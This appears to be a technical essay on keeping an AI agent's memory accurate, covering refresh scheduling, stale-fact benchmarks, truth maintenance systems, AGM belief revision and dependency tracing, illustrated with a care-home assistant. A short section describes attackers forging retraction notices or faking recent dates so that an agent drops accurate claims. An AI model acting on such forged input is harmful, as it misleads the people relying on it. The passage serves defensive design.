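If the assistant relies on hundreds of sources, it can't check them all every day. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every source equally often works better than checking the fastest-changing ones most often. In their example, one page changes nine times a day and another once a day, and there is time for one check. In a simplified version where the fast page changes once in each ninth of the day and the slow page changes once during the day, checking the slow page gains a quarter of a day of freshness on average. Checking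 the fast page gains only 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

They also worked out the best split for five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, given five checks a day in total:

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of checks per day | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |

The page that changes most often gets no checks at all. By their formula, this split keeps the copies current 37.4 percent of the time on average, against 36.5 percent for equal checks and 31.7 percent for checks in proportion to the rate of change. Equal checking is nearly as good as the best split here, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often each source changes. If the aim is to limit how long copies stay out of date, the best split gives every page between 0.84 and 1.09 checks.

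This calculation gives every page the same importance, which would be a mistake in the care home, where a wrong price costs some money but a wrong dosage could injure a resident. One simple extension is to multiply each source's freshness by the harm an outdated copy could do, then maximize the total. If a source matters a great deal and changes too fast to track, such as a resident's current medication, it is better for the agent to look it up each time than to remember it.

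Stakes also depend on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably use the address unchecked for printed documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. If the agent can't confirm the address, it should decline to ship.

An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the address is wrong, declining to ship costs 20 dollars, and a check costs 2 dollars and is right nine times in ten. If a misdelivery would cost less than about 62 dollars, the agent should ship without checking. Between 62 and 1,440 dollars, it should check first. Above 1,440 dollars, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmation would leave too much risk. A more reliable check would raise that upper limit.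 On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool tasks, the paper's system spent 33.9 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved an action that the paper's gate-level measure counted as harmful, but the paper's system went ahead in only 44 percent of cases.

### Agents choose poor checks

An agent that chooses its own checks may leave the most important memory unchecked. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models a business problem and six one-line memories, and let them look up the sources of at most two. One memory said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, and a model that looked up the memory's source would also see the newer record.

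The main run used three Claude models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and three versions of GPT-5.6. These models looked up the ban in 20 percent of episodes, but in 67 percent when Nakayashiki removed only the ban from the memory. When the ban was out of date, their decisions matched the old memory 77 percent of the time. Forcing one of the two checks onto that memory raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, and from 92 to 247 out of 250 for ten further models.

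The models mostly used the correction once they saw it, but they used their checks on other memories. Adding the date of the latest source record to every memory didn't clearly help, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition raised matching decisions from 16 to all 150. This test may have unusually favored the instruction, since the outdated ban always applied to the most tempting action. The models also looked up the ban more often when they were allowed more checks, reaching 89 percent of the time with four checks for six memories.

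Newer models may respond differently to an instruction about what to check. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) reports that with a stated criterion for what to check, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 each picked the intended memory in all 40 episodes. With Fable 5.1, the criterion raised the number of such episodes only from 13 to 17. Having ordinary software schedule the important checks seems safer than relying on an instruction.

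### When a message contradicts memory

Some changes reach the assistant as ordinary messages. For example, a manager writes that a pack now costs 13 dollars, but the price in the assistant's memory is still 12. To notice the conflict, the assistant has to find the old fact and recognize that the new one contradicts it.

Many memory systems find related facts by *embedding similarity*. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This works well for finding an earlier claim but poorly for showing that it is out of date. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ only in the port number, so their lists may be more alike than those for two different wordings of the same fact.

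Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity can distinguish contradictions from duplicates, using 98 labelled pairs of facts. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, and duplicates 0.80. Similarity separated duplicates from all other pairs with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other pairs included unrelated and mergeable facts as well as contradictions, but the two averages also suggest that similarity distinguishes contradictions from duplicates poorly. *StaleBench* (2026) reports a similar problem at the search step, where similarity returned the outdated version of real facts 53 percent of the time.

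Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule to detect changed facts. It splits each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "service, port, 8080". If a new fact has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different object, the system retires the old fact and keeps it as history. Across four small benchmarks of software facts, a model forced to answer from ordinary similarity search gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time. With MemStrata, it gave the outdated value at most 3 percent of the time. The benchmarks used simple template sentences in which each relation had exactly one value.

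Many relations have several values at once. If Ana manages Oak House and then starts managing Elm House too, the rule would wrongly retire the first fact. *TASK Memory* (2026) found that a rule based only on matching keys wrongly retired 47 percent of memories in a collection that was all about the same subject. Such a rule would also miss the retraction of T, because the retraction supplies no new value for "the supplement reduces falls".

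Leaving both versions in memory and trusting the model to pick the newer one is also risky. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, including the current fact, and told them that higher numbers were newer. When they swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The outdated versions often matched real-world knowledge and the new ones were made up, which probably made the effect larger. Still, once the assistant notices a change, it should mark the old fact as inactive.

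### Changes that nobody states

Suppose the assistant remembers that deliveries go to the rear storeroom, and a manager later mentions that builders are turning that room into a bedroom. There is no notice of a change, no source's hash has changed, and the manager's message doesn't mention deliveries, so the assistant has to infer that the delivery instructions no longer hold.

STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, tests this ability with 400 scenarios about everyday life. In each one, a user says something that supports a belief and later says something that makes that belief untrue, without announcing the change. The two statements appear in separate conversations, among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them.

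Half of the scenarios are Type I conflicts, where both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In Type II conflicts, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

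Each scenario comes with three probes, for 1,200 questions in all:

- **State resolution** asks directly about the old belief: does the user still cycle to work?
- **Premise resistance** takes the old belief for granted: since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Implicit policy adaptation** asks for ordinary help that depends on the change: can you suggest a commute for this week?

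A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before each slash and Type II after it. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 was added after the paper and comes from the project's code repository (icedreamc, *STALE and CUP-Mem*).

| System | Overall | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation |
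|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 |
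| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 |
| A-MEM | 5.1 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

The other models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (22.4 percent overall), Qwen3.5-9B (14.6), GPT-5.4 nano (9.8), MiniMax-M2.5 (5.5) and Llama 3.3 70B (2.6). One more memory system, LiCoMemory, scored 7.6 percent. All the memory systems, including CUPMem, ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, so their low scores are weak evidence of how they would do with a better one. Still, of the existing systems, only LightMem clearly scored higher than GPT-4o-mini did without a memory system.

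Most systems did worst on the premise resistance probe. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92 percent of Type I changes when asked directly, but rejected the outdated premise only 30 percent of the time. This is a problem for the care home because managers will phrase requests as if the old claim were still true: "Since the supplement reduces falls, how many packs do we need for Elm House?"

LightMem's main problem was in storing new information, not in finding it later. Its searches returned the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct and premise questions, but even when they did, it failed 56 percent of the direct questions and 99 percent of the premise ones. When LightMem stored a new statement, the old one was among the top three related memories in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update.

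CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, does this work when information arrives:

1. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation, and a model decides whether to keep each related old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
2. It also looks for affected memories in other areas of the user's life, so that an injury leads it to re-examine the commute.
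3. When it answers, it relies only on memories still marked active and rejects premises that depend on stale ones.

This raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. But CUPMem remained weak at giving suitable advice without a hint, scoring 32 and 43 percent on adaptation, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) attributes these failures to the answering stage, and proposes checking each premise of a draft answer and labelling it valid, stale or unknown. CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of areas of life, and costs about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

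All 400 scenarios contain a real change, so STALE shows when an assistant keeps outdated information but hardly tests whether it discards information that is still valid. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry spell, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there. The user might be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask before changing the address.

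The scores date from the first half of 2026, and current models may do better. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, later ran the Type II scenarios in a different setting, where an agent rejoins a team after an absence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8 percent with their system, TRACE, and 70.3 percent with the best simpler policy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 54.4 and 26.9 percent, so the results still depend heavily on the model. On a small subset with a Qwen model, CUPMem reached 80.6 percent and TRACE 58.9, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. Systems also did poorly at this kind of reasoning on another benchmark, *MEME*, where six memory systems averaged 2.9 percent on questions about the knock-on effects of a change, and most stronger models did not close the gap.

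### Classifying the change

Before it repairs anything, the assistant should decide what kind of change it has found. Besides a misprint and a price rise, there are at least three other possibilities for the price list:

| What the assistant learns | Kind of change | What it should re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| The March list had a misprint | Correction | Everything that used 12 dollars since March, including the email |
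| The price rose on 1 September | Supersession | Budgets and orders from September onward |
| The supplier has withdrawn the list and will send another | Retraction | Everything that used the list, with no new price to put in yet |
| 13 dollars applies to orders under 100 packs | None, since both prices hold | Only the missing condition on the stored price |
| The web page now shows 13 dollars, without explanation | Unknown | Reorders, which should wait until the supplier explains |

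The fourth row is easy to overlook. *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) distinguishes facts that change over time, facts that contradict each other, and facts that hold under different conditions. Systems can be good at handling one kind and bad at another. On its benchmark, according to *EMIR²* (2026), Mem0 correctly answered 77 percent of the questions about conditional facts, but only 12 percent of those about changes over time and 19 percent of those about contradictions.

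The assistant should store the notice, the date the new information takes effect and the reason for the change. If neither the old source nor the new one gives a reason, the assistant can record it as "unknown" and ask the supplier, who may know.

### Checking that a notice is genuine

A retraction notice is a source too, and it can be mistaken or forged. If an agent withdraws claims whenever it receives a notice, anyone who can send one can make it withdraw accurate claims. A competitor could send the assistant an email falsely saying that the journal has retracted T, and the assistant might then cancel the order and send three managers a false correction.

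Forged retraction notices aimed at agents appear to be hypothetical so far, but there is evidence that models trust whatever information looks newest. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the plain note, but followed it in up to 100 percent of cases when it looked more recent and more plausible. Across all the variations, a later date made this model 56 percentage points more likely to follow the note, while an official-sounding source added only 14. The date only had to be one day later. Dates are easy to fake, though much larger models may be better at resisting this.

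The assistant should confirm the notice through a channel it already trusts. For T, it can open the journal's page using the address it recorded in March, not a link in the email. It also has to check whether the sender has the authority to make the change. The supplier can change its own prices but can't retract a medical trial, even from a genuine email account. TRACE checks authorization separately from dates so that a recent record from someone without authority doesn't pass as current.

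While it waits for confirmation, the assistant can stop repeating C1 and hold any new orders, since both steps are easy to reverse. But keeping a claim is sometimes more cautious than pausing it. If an unverified message says that a resident's nut allergy was recorded by mistake, the assistant should keep the warning in place until a nurse confirms the change.

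## Tracing the effects of a change through recorded reasons

The assistant has confirmed on the journal's page that T has been retracted, and now has to find everything in its memory that depended on T. If it recorded in March why it believed each thing, an ordinary program can do the tracing without a language model. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the late 1970s. Philosophers later questioned whether a reasoner should keep track of its reasons at all.

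### Doyle's truth maintenance system

According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT and published it in a journal a year later. The system is a separate module that works alongside a problem solver. The problem solver draws conclusions and passes each one to the module with its reasons, and the module works out which conclusions currently have support. The module treats conclusions as symbols, without interpreting them, so it works equally well for trial results and prices.

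In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) represents each item as a *node*, labelled IN if the system currently believes it and OUT if not. A *justification* consists of the node it supports, a list of nodes that must be IN for it to be valid, and a list of nodes that must be OUT. A node is IN exactly when it has a valid justification that traces back to premises without going in a circle.

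A node is OUT when the system has no valid reason to believe it. OUT does not mean false, and the system may have no reason to believe the opposite either. This makes OUT the right label for a retracted source.

The list of nodes that must be OUT lets the assistant hold beliefs by default. For example, it can believe T unless a node N, "the journal has retracted T", is IN. The table shows the care-home case in this form, leaving out the price rise. The email's node stands for "this email is still sound" and the order's node for "there is still a good reason for this order", because changing a label cannot undo the sending of the email.

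| Node | Justifications | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | The journal's page, from September | OUT | IN |
| T | Holds unless N is IN | IN | OUT |
| W | Premise | IN | IN |
| V | T and W together | IN | OUT |
| P | Premise | IN | IN |
| C1 | T, or V | IN | OUT |
| C2 | P | IN | IN |
| R (email) | C1 and C2 together | IN | OUT |
| Order | C1 and C2 together | IN | OUT |

The relabelling takes four steps:

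1. The assistant adds N. The only justification for T is no longer valid, so T goes OUT.
2. The program follows the dependency edges forward from T and suspends the label of everything it reaches, which is V, C1, the email and the order. It never reaches P or C2.
3. For each suspended node, it looks for a justification that is valid using only nodes whose labels are settled. V needs T, C1 needs T or V, and the email and the order need C1, so it finds none.
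4. It labels the remaining suspended nodes OUT.

The whole email goes OUT, including the price, because it is a single node.

Nothing has been lost, because the justifications are still stored. If N turns out to rest on a forged page, the assistant removes N's justification, and the same procedure turns T, V, C1, the email and the order back to IN without rereading anything. A small puzzle in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) shows how much work this can save. It has three unknowns with two possible values each, and every value requires a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. A program that goes back to its last choice whenever a combination fails needs 14. If it also keeps each result with its justification, it needs six, one for each value. For the assistant, the slow calculation would be a model reading a long report.

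Default beliefs can cause trouble, though. If the system believes A unless B is IN, and B unless A is IN, two labellings are acceptable and the system has no basis for choosing between them. If it believes A unless A itself is IN, no labelling is acceptable. Doyle says the worst-case time for an update grows with the cube of the number of beliefs when no justification uses an OUT list, but can grow exponentially when some do. The assistant can avoid circular defaults by using OUT lists only for notices about sources, provided that no notice depends on the assistant's own conclusions.

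### Why circular support must not count

Suppose that in April the assistant writes a nutrition plan stating that the supplement reduces falls, and gives C1 as the reason. When someone asks about falls again in May, the assistant finds the plan in its memory and records it as a further justification for C1. C1 and the plan now support each other.

When T fails, a program that only checked whether each node still had a valid justification would leave both the plan and C1 IN, because each justifies the other, even though neither has support from outside the pair. Step 2 prevents this by suspending both labels at once, so that neither node can keep the other IN.

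Loops like this should be common in memories such as Mem0's, which store the agent's own statements alongside the user's. Doyle allows circular justifications, which arise naturally whenever two claims imply each other, but a claim needs support from outside the loop to stay in use. If the assistant later finds good independent evidence for C1, both C1 and the plan come back into use.

### Labelling claims with the assumptions they need

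Doyle's system holds one set of labels at a time. To find out what would happen if T failed, the assistant would have to mark T as failed, relabel everything and then undo the change. De Kleer instead labels each node with every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to derive it, except sets that lead to a contradiction. He calls each set an *environment*.

The sources T, W and P have the labels {T}, {W} and {P}. V needs both T and W, so its label is {T, W}. C1 follows from T, which gives {T}, and from V, which gives {T, W}. Because {T, W} contains {T}, it is redundant, and C1's label is just {T}. The same simplification reduced C1's provenance polynomial to T.

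The result depends on how the assistant recorded the review in March:

| Item | Label if V is derived from T and W | Label if V is an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| V | {T, W} | {V} |
| C1 | {T} | {T}, {V} |
| C2 | {P} | {P} |
| Email, order | {T, P} | {T, P}, {V, P} |

After the retraction, the assistant still trusts W and P. A claim stands if at least one of its environments contains only trusted sources. Without any relabelling, C2 passes this test and C1 fails it. But if the assistant had entered V as an independent source, V would still be trusted, and C1 would wrongly pass because of its environment {V}, just as it would with a polynomial.

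De Kleer's design can also keep incompatible possibilities at the same time, while Doyle's system would have to pick one. Suppose the supplier's page shows 13 dollars without explanation, and it isn't yet clear which price applies to an order the assistant has already placed. The assistant can record that the two prices can't both apply, which de Kleer calls a *nogood*, and keep two budgets until the supplier replies, 2,400 dollars under one assumption and 2,600 under the other.

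The drawback is the size of the labels. With n assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ environments, and ordinary use can produce a great many of them. For example, if a report combines ten facts, each confirmed by three separate sources, any choice of one source per fact is enough to derive the report, so its label has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, environments. The same information takes only 31 justifications in Doyle's form, 30 linking a source to a fact and one linking the facts to the report. Anything the assistant builds on the report inherits the long label.

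De Kleer acknowledges that his design suits problems with many solutions to compare, and that it requires extra work when one solution is enough. A care-home assistant mostly needs one current set of claims, so it could store plain justifications for every claim and work out environments only for the few behind a large order or a medical decision.

### Delete and rederive

Many databases have the same problem because they store the results of a query or a set of rules in advance. When someone deletes an input row, the system has to work out which stored results to delete too. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) introduced algorithms for updating such results without recomputing everything, including one that became known as delete-and-rederive. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) describes its three phases.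 To illustrate them with a variant of the care-home case, suppose that by September the assistant has read the four trials in W for itself and recorded them as a further reason for C1.

1. **Overdelete.** Remove everything that depends on T in any way: V, C1, the email and the order.
2. **Rederive.** Check whether each removed item still follows directly from what is left. C1 follows from W, so it returns. V does not.
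3. **Insert.** Add back whatever follows from the returned items. The email and the order follow from C1 and C2, so they return too.

Only V stays out. In the original case, where the assistant has never read W, the second phase finds nothing, and the result is the same as with Doyle's method.

The first phase deliberately invalidates more claims than necessary, so the assistant must finish all three phases before it acts on the result. If it wrote to the managers after the first phase, it would withdraw a claim that a later phase would restore.

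Gupta and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, which stores a count of each item's derivations and deletes the item when its count reaches zero. The program never has to search for alternative derivations. In the original case, C1 starts at two. When T fails, C1 drops to one and V drops to zero, which removes C1's last derivation. The method fails when the nutrition plan is added as a third derivation of C1. C1 then falls only to one and the plan stays at one, and because each supports the other, neither is ever deleted. Database systems therefore use plain counting only where the rules contain no loops.

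Searching for alternatives can take longer than building the results did. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues' paper, each of 1,000 care-home residents takes one medicine that everyone takes and one that nobody else takes, and a rule lists every pair of medicines that some resident takes together. Building the list takes a few thousand lookups. If the company then deletes all the medicines that only one resident takes, the program has to check for each lost pair whether some other resident still takes both. If it starts from the shared medicine each time, it goes through all 1,000 residents for each of 1,000 pairs, which takes a million lookups. Hu and colleagues combined the search with counting, using counts for the rules without loops, and their versions were usually much faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

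An agent has fewer items than a large database, but each one may be far slower to check. Looking up another recorded reason for C1 takes almost no time, but asking a model to reread four trials and decide whether C1 follows is much more work. The assistant should wait to do that until it knows which items need it.

### Choosing between conflicting beliefs

The methods so far start from a source that is known to have failed. Sometimes the assistant learns only that its beliefs can't all be true. Suppose its memory contains three facts about the storeroom:

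- the delivery note shows that 200 packs arrived
- the carers' tally shows that residents have used 50
- nobody has taken packs out for any other purpose

It follows that 150 packs are left, but a manager counts only 120. The recorded reasons lead from "150 packs" back to the three facts, which narrows the search for the error. However, nobody has retracted any of the facts, and the dependency graph doesn't show which one is wrong.

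The AGM theory of belief revision, mentioned earlier for its contrast between revision and update, deals with this kind of choice. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes all their logical consequences, and defines three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + α, adds the belief α and everything that follows from it, even if the result is contradictory.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ α, removes enough beliefs that α no longer follows.
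- *Revision*, K ∗ α, adds α and keeps the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of the other two:

K ∗ α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α

To accept the manager's count, the assistant removes beliefs until the rest no longer imply that the number differs from 120, then adds the belief that it is 120.

The AGM postulates require the change to be as small as possible. As *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarizes them, the agent must believe the new information, and if that information is consistent with its earlier beliefs, it must keep them all. This doesn't settle the storeroom case, because dropping any one of the delivery figure, the tally or the belief that nobody took packs would restore consistency, and none of these changes is contained in another.

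AGM therefore adds a ranking called *epistemic entrenchment*. When the agent has to give up one of two beliefs, it gives up the less entrenched one, and if they are equally entrenched, it gives up both. A belief must also rank at least as high as anything that implies it, since the agent can't keep a claim while rejecting its consequences. If the delivery note matches the supplier's invoice and the carers fill in the tally by hand at the end of a shift, the tally should rank lowest. The assistant drops the tally's figure of 50, keeps the other two facts and adds the count of 120. Together these imply that residents have used 80 packs.

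Doyle's 1979 system included a method for resolving conflicts called dependency-directed backtracking. When the problem solver marks a node as a contradiction, the backtracker traces the node's support and defeats one of the default assumptions underneath. It picks from those that don't depend on other assumptions, so the choice is based on an assumption's position in the graph, not its reliability. If the contradiction rests only on firm premises, the backtracker leaves it in place.

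AGM's weak point is the source of its ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on how to get a ranking from users, data or experts, and that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. Doyle lists several plausible grounds for ranking one belief above another, such as that it is more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable, or from a higher authority. These can conflict, and Doyle argues that merging them into one ranking runs into Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once.

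But a company doesn't need to rank everything its assistant believes. It could write a few rules for the kinds of source that often disagree, such as trusting invoices over hand-kept tallies, and have the assistant ask a person about other conflicts. This is usually better than AGM's rule for ties, which discards both beliefs even though one is probably true.

AGM also assumes that the new information deserves acceptance. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* states explicitly that the agent must have some good reason to prefer the new information to its old beliefs. An agent relying on AGM alone would therefore accept a forged retraction notice.

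### The case against keeping reasons

In Doyle's system, an agent needs a reason for each belief and drops the belief when its last reason is gone. Philosophers call this the *foundations* view. On the *coherence* view, which AGM exemplifies, the agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of where it came from. Gilbert Harman, in his book *Change in View* (1986), and Peter Gärdenfors, in a 1990 article, argued for coherence and against storing reasons. Doyle describes and answers their arguments.

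Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often went on believing it after the original evidence had been completely discredited. He concluded that people don't keep track of their justifications. Doyle accepts the findings but doubts that they matter for software, since people may want a program that reasons differently from them if it gives better results. That seems right for the care home, because a manager who has forgotten where C1 came from especially needs an assistant that remembers.

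Harman also held that a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up. Doyle replies that a foundations system can include this principle as a separate justification, which supports a claim unless someone has directly challenged it. The reply works as logic, but the journal challenged T and not C1, so the default justification would stay valid and C1 would stay IN. An assistant that counts "I have believed this for six months without trouble" as a reason will miss most retractions. The default is safer for minor facts that nobody is about to act on, such as the floor a storeroom is on, when the page they came from has simply disappeared.

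Gärdenfors's main objection was that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He argued that the benefits are much smaller because justifications are seldom withdrawn. Doyle objects that Gärdenfors didn't analyze how much work this takes or compare it with the work his own approach requires. If an entrenchment ranking contains the same information as the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work.

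Gärdenfors's last argument was that a good ranking of beliefs makes recording reasons unnecessary, because they can be recovered from the ranking. In his example, an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing a hat. If the agent stops believing that it is raining, whether it should still believe that Oscar is wearing a hat depends on which of two other beliefs is more entrenched, "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" or "it is raining or Oscar has his hat on". If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the first is more entrenched, and the agent should also stop believing that he is wearing one. Otherwise, it should keep that belief.

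The method fails when a belief has several independent reasons. Under the definition Gärdenfors discussed, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first also means giving up the second. If two equally entrenched beliefs each support a third on their own, giving up either one leaves the third in place, so neither counts as a reason. Asking which individual sources C1 required gave a misleading empty list for the same reason.

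A ranking also doesn't include the reasons behind it. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agent memories that store confidence scores. If a belief's score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, the number alone doesn't show which facts lowered it or under what conditions. The paper's system keeps a log of evidence for each rule the agent has learned, and preserves the log even after it retires the rule.

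### Does the cost argument apply to a machine?

Remembering the origin of every belief would be an enormous burden for a person, but for a machine, storage is the smallest part of that burden. At the 80 bytes per edge measured for Tether, a million edges take up 80 megabytes. Tether also shows that the edges don't have to take up space in the model's context window.

Writing the edges does cost something, because a model has to decide what each claim depends on. The alternative is to store no edges and recheck old claims before reusing them whenever any source fails, as with the global flush in the FALLOUT experiments. Suppose that recording the reasons for a claim costs r tokens and rechecking a claim costs k tokens. Over the period in question f sources fail, each failure affects a share s of the claims, and after each failure the assistant reuses a share u of them. Per stored claim, the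 flush costs f·u·k, and recording reasons costs r + f·u·s·k. Recording is cheaper when

r < f · u · (1 − s) · k

Suppose recording the reasons for a claim takes 500 tokens, rechecking a claim takes 5,000, and each source failure affects 5 percent of claims. If the assistant reuses 20 percent of its claims after each failure, recording saves more tokens than it uses by the first failure. If it reuses only 2 percent, that takes six failures. So Gärdenfors has a point about an agent that has few failing sources and seldom consults its large memory. These figures are invented, and the comparison holds only if the recorded edges are correct.

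The calculation covers only claims that the assistant uses again. Nobody rechecks an email that three managers read in March, because the assistant has no need to reuse it. Without recorded reasons, the company would have to check every message the assistant had sent to find those that relied on T. Harman and Gärdenfors were writing about how a reasoner should change its own mind, and a reasoner may reasonably let its old beliefs stand until they cause trouble. But when other people have acted on a belief, the trouble falls on them. An agent that informs others and spends their money should therefore keep its reasons at least for the claims it sends or acts on.

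### Kumiho

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, an agent memory system designed to combine the two traditions. Kumiho stores memories in a graph and never changes a stored version. If a client's preference changes from warm colours to cool ones, the system adds a new version, links it to the old one with a "Supersedes" edge and moves the pointer that marks the current version. The agent sees the old preference only if it requests it.

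Park proves that these operations satisfy the basic AGM postulates for revision and two further rules for minimal change, Relevance and Core-Retainment. The proof covers only simple statements made of a subject, a relation and an object, and Park leaves two supplementary AGM postulates open. Park also rejects, with good reason, an AGM rule called Recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back must restore everything that was removed with it. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana is a night nurse, and therefore that she works nights. It hears that she doesn't work nights and drops both beliefs. If it later learns that she works nights as a cleaner, Recovery would make it believe again that she is a night nurse.

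The software passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios for these rules, some of them with long dependency chains. Cui and colleagues cite Kumiho as showing that formal guarantees of this kind are practical for agent memory. The tests show that the program follows its specification, but following the AGM rules isn't enough to deal with a retraction. Under the usual definition of Relevance, an agent that removes one belief may also remove a second only if the second helped to imply the first. C1 doesn't help to imply that T is sound, so if the assistant has stored C1 as a separate item, Relevance requires it to keep C1 when it removes T.

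To find C1, Kumiho uses a different function, AnalyzeImpact, which follows "Depends_On" edges to later conclusions that may need re-evaluation. This is Doyle's forward trace from the failed source, and it finds C1 only if a person or model recorded the edge from C1 to T.

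## Tracing effects through memory written in ordinary language

Doyle's program can relabel C1 in September only if the assistant recorded in March exactly what C1 depended on. Most agents keep no such record. Their memory contains notes such as "Elm House: more falls this winter, starting the supplement at breakfast", which mentions neither C1 nor T. Before a program can trace the retraction through such notes, a language model has to infer which ones depend on which others, and it will sometimes be wrong.

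### How StateGraph finds dependencies

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a memory system built around this judgment. A model splits each observation into short statements called states. When new information arrives, StateGraph first marks the states that the information directly updates or contradicts, then looks for other states that depend on them.

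Checking every pair of states would take too many model calls, so StateGraph first picks out candidate pairs, using six kinds of clue:

- Both states concern the same person, event or task.
- The agent inferred one from the other.
- A tool took one as input and produced the other.
- The agent committed to a plan because of one of them.
- Both apply to the same limited period.
- Words such as "because", "since" or "so we can" connect them.

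The model then decides which states depend on which others. Similar wording can make two states a candidate pair, but it doesn't prove that one depends on the other. For example, two facts about the same meeting may be independent, and a meeting's time may depend on a flight even if their descriptions share no words.

For each remaining pair, the model answers a counterfactual question: if the first state were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same, would the second still hold? The answer determines the label:

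- **STRICT**: the second state fails without the first.
- **WEAK**: the first state contributes, but without it the second either has other support or becomes uncertain.
- **NONE**: the second state is unaffected, so the two were merely related.

In one of the paper's cases, a parcel is going to 12 Elm Street. The courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the label's route, and a queued email tells Lena to expect the parcel on Thursday. Then the user changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph labelled all three links STRICT and marked the label, the estimate and the email as stale. It did not mark the record of a handwritten gift note, although the note concerned the same parcel.

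### What happens when a state fails

StateGraph follows the edges outward from the failed state. At each state it reaches, the model searches for independent support, meaning current evidence that is sufficient by itself and doesn't pass through the failed state. Circular support doesn't count. The result depends on both the label and the search:

| Edge | Independent support | Result |
|---|---|---|
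| STRICT | None | Stale, or needs recomputing |
| STRICT | Found | Stays current, with the new support |
| WEAK | None | Uncertain |
| WEAK | Found | Stays current |
| NONE | Not checked | No change |
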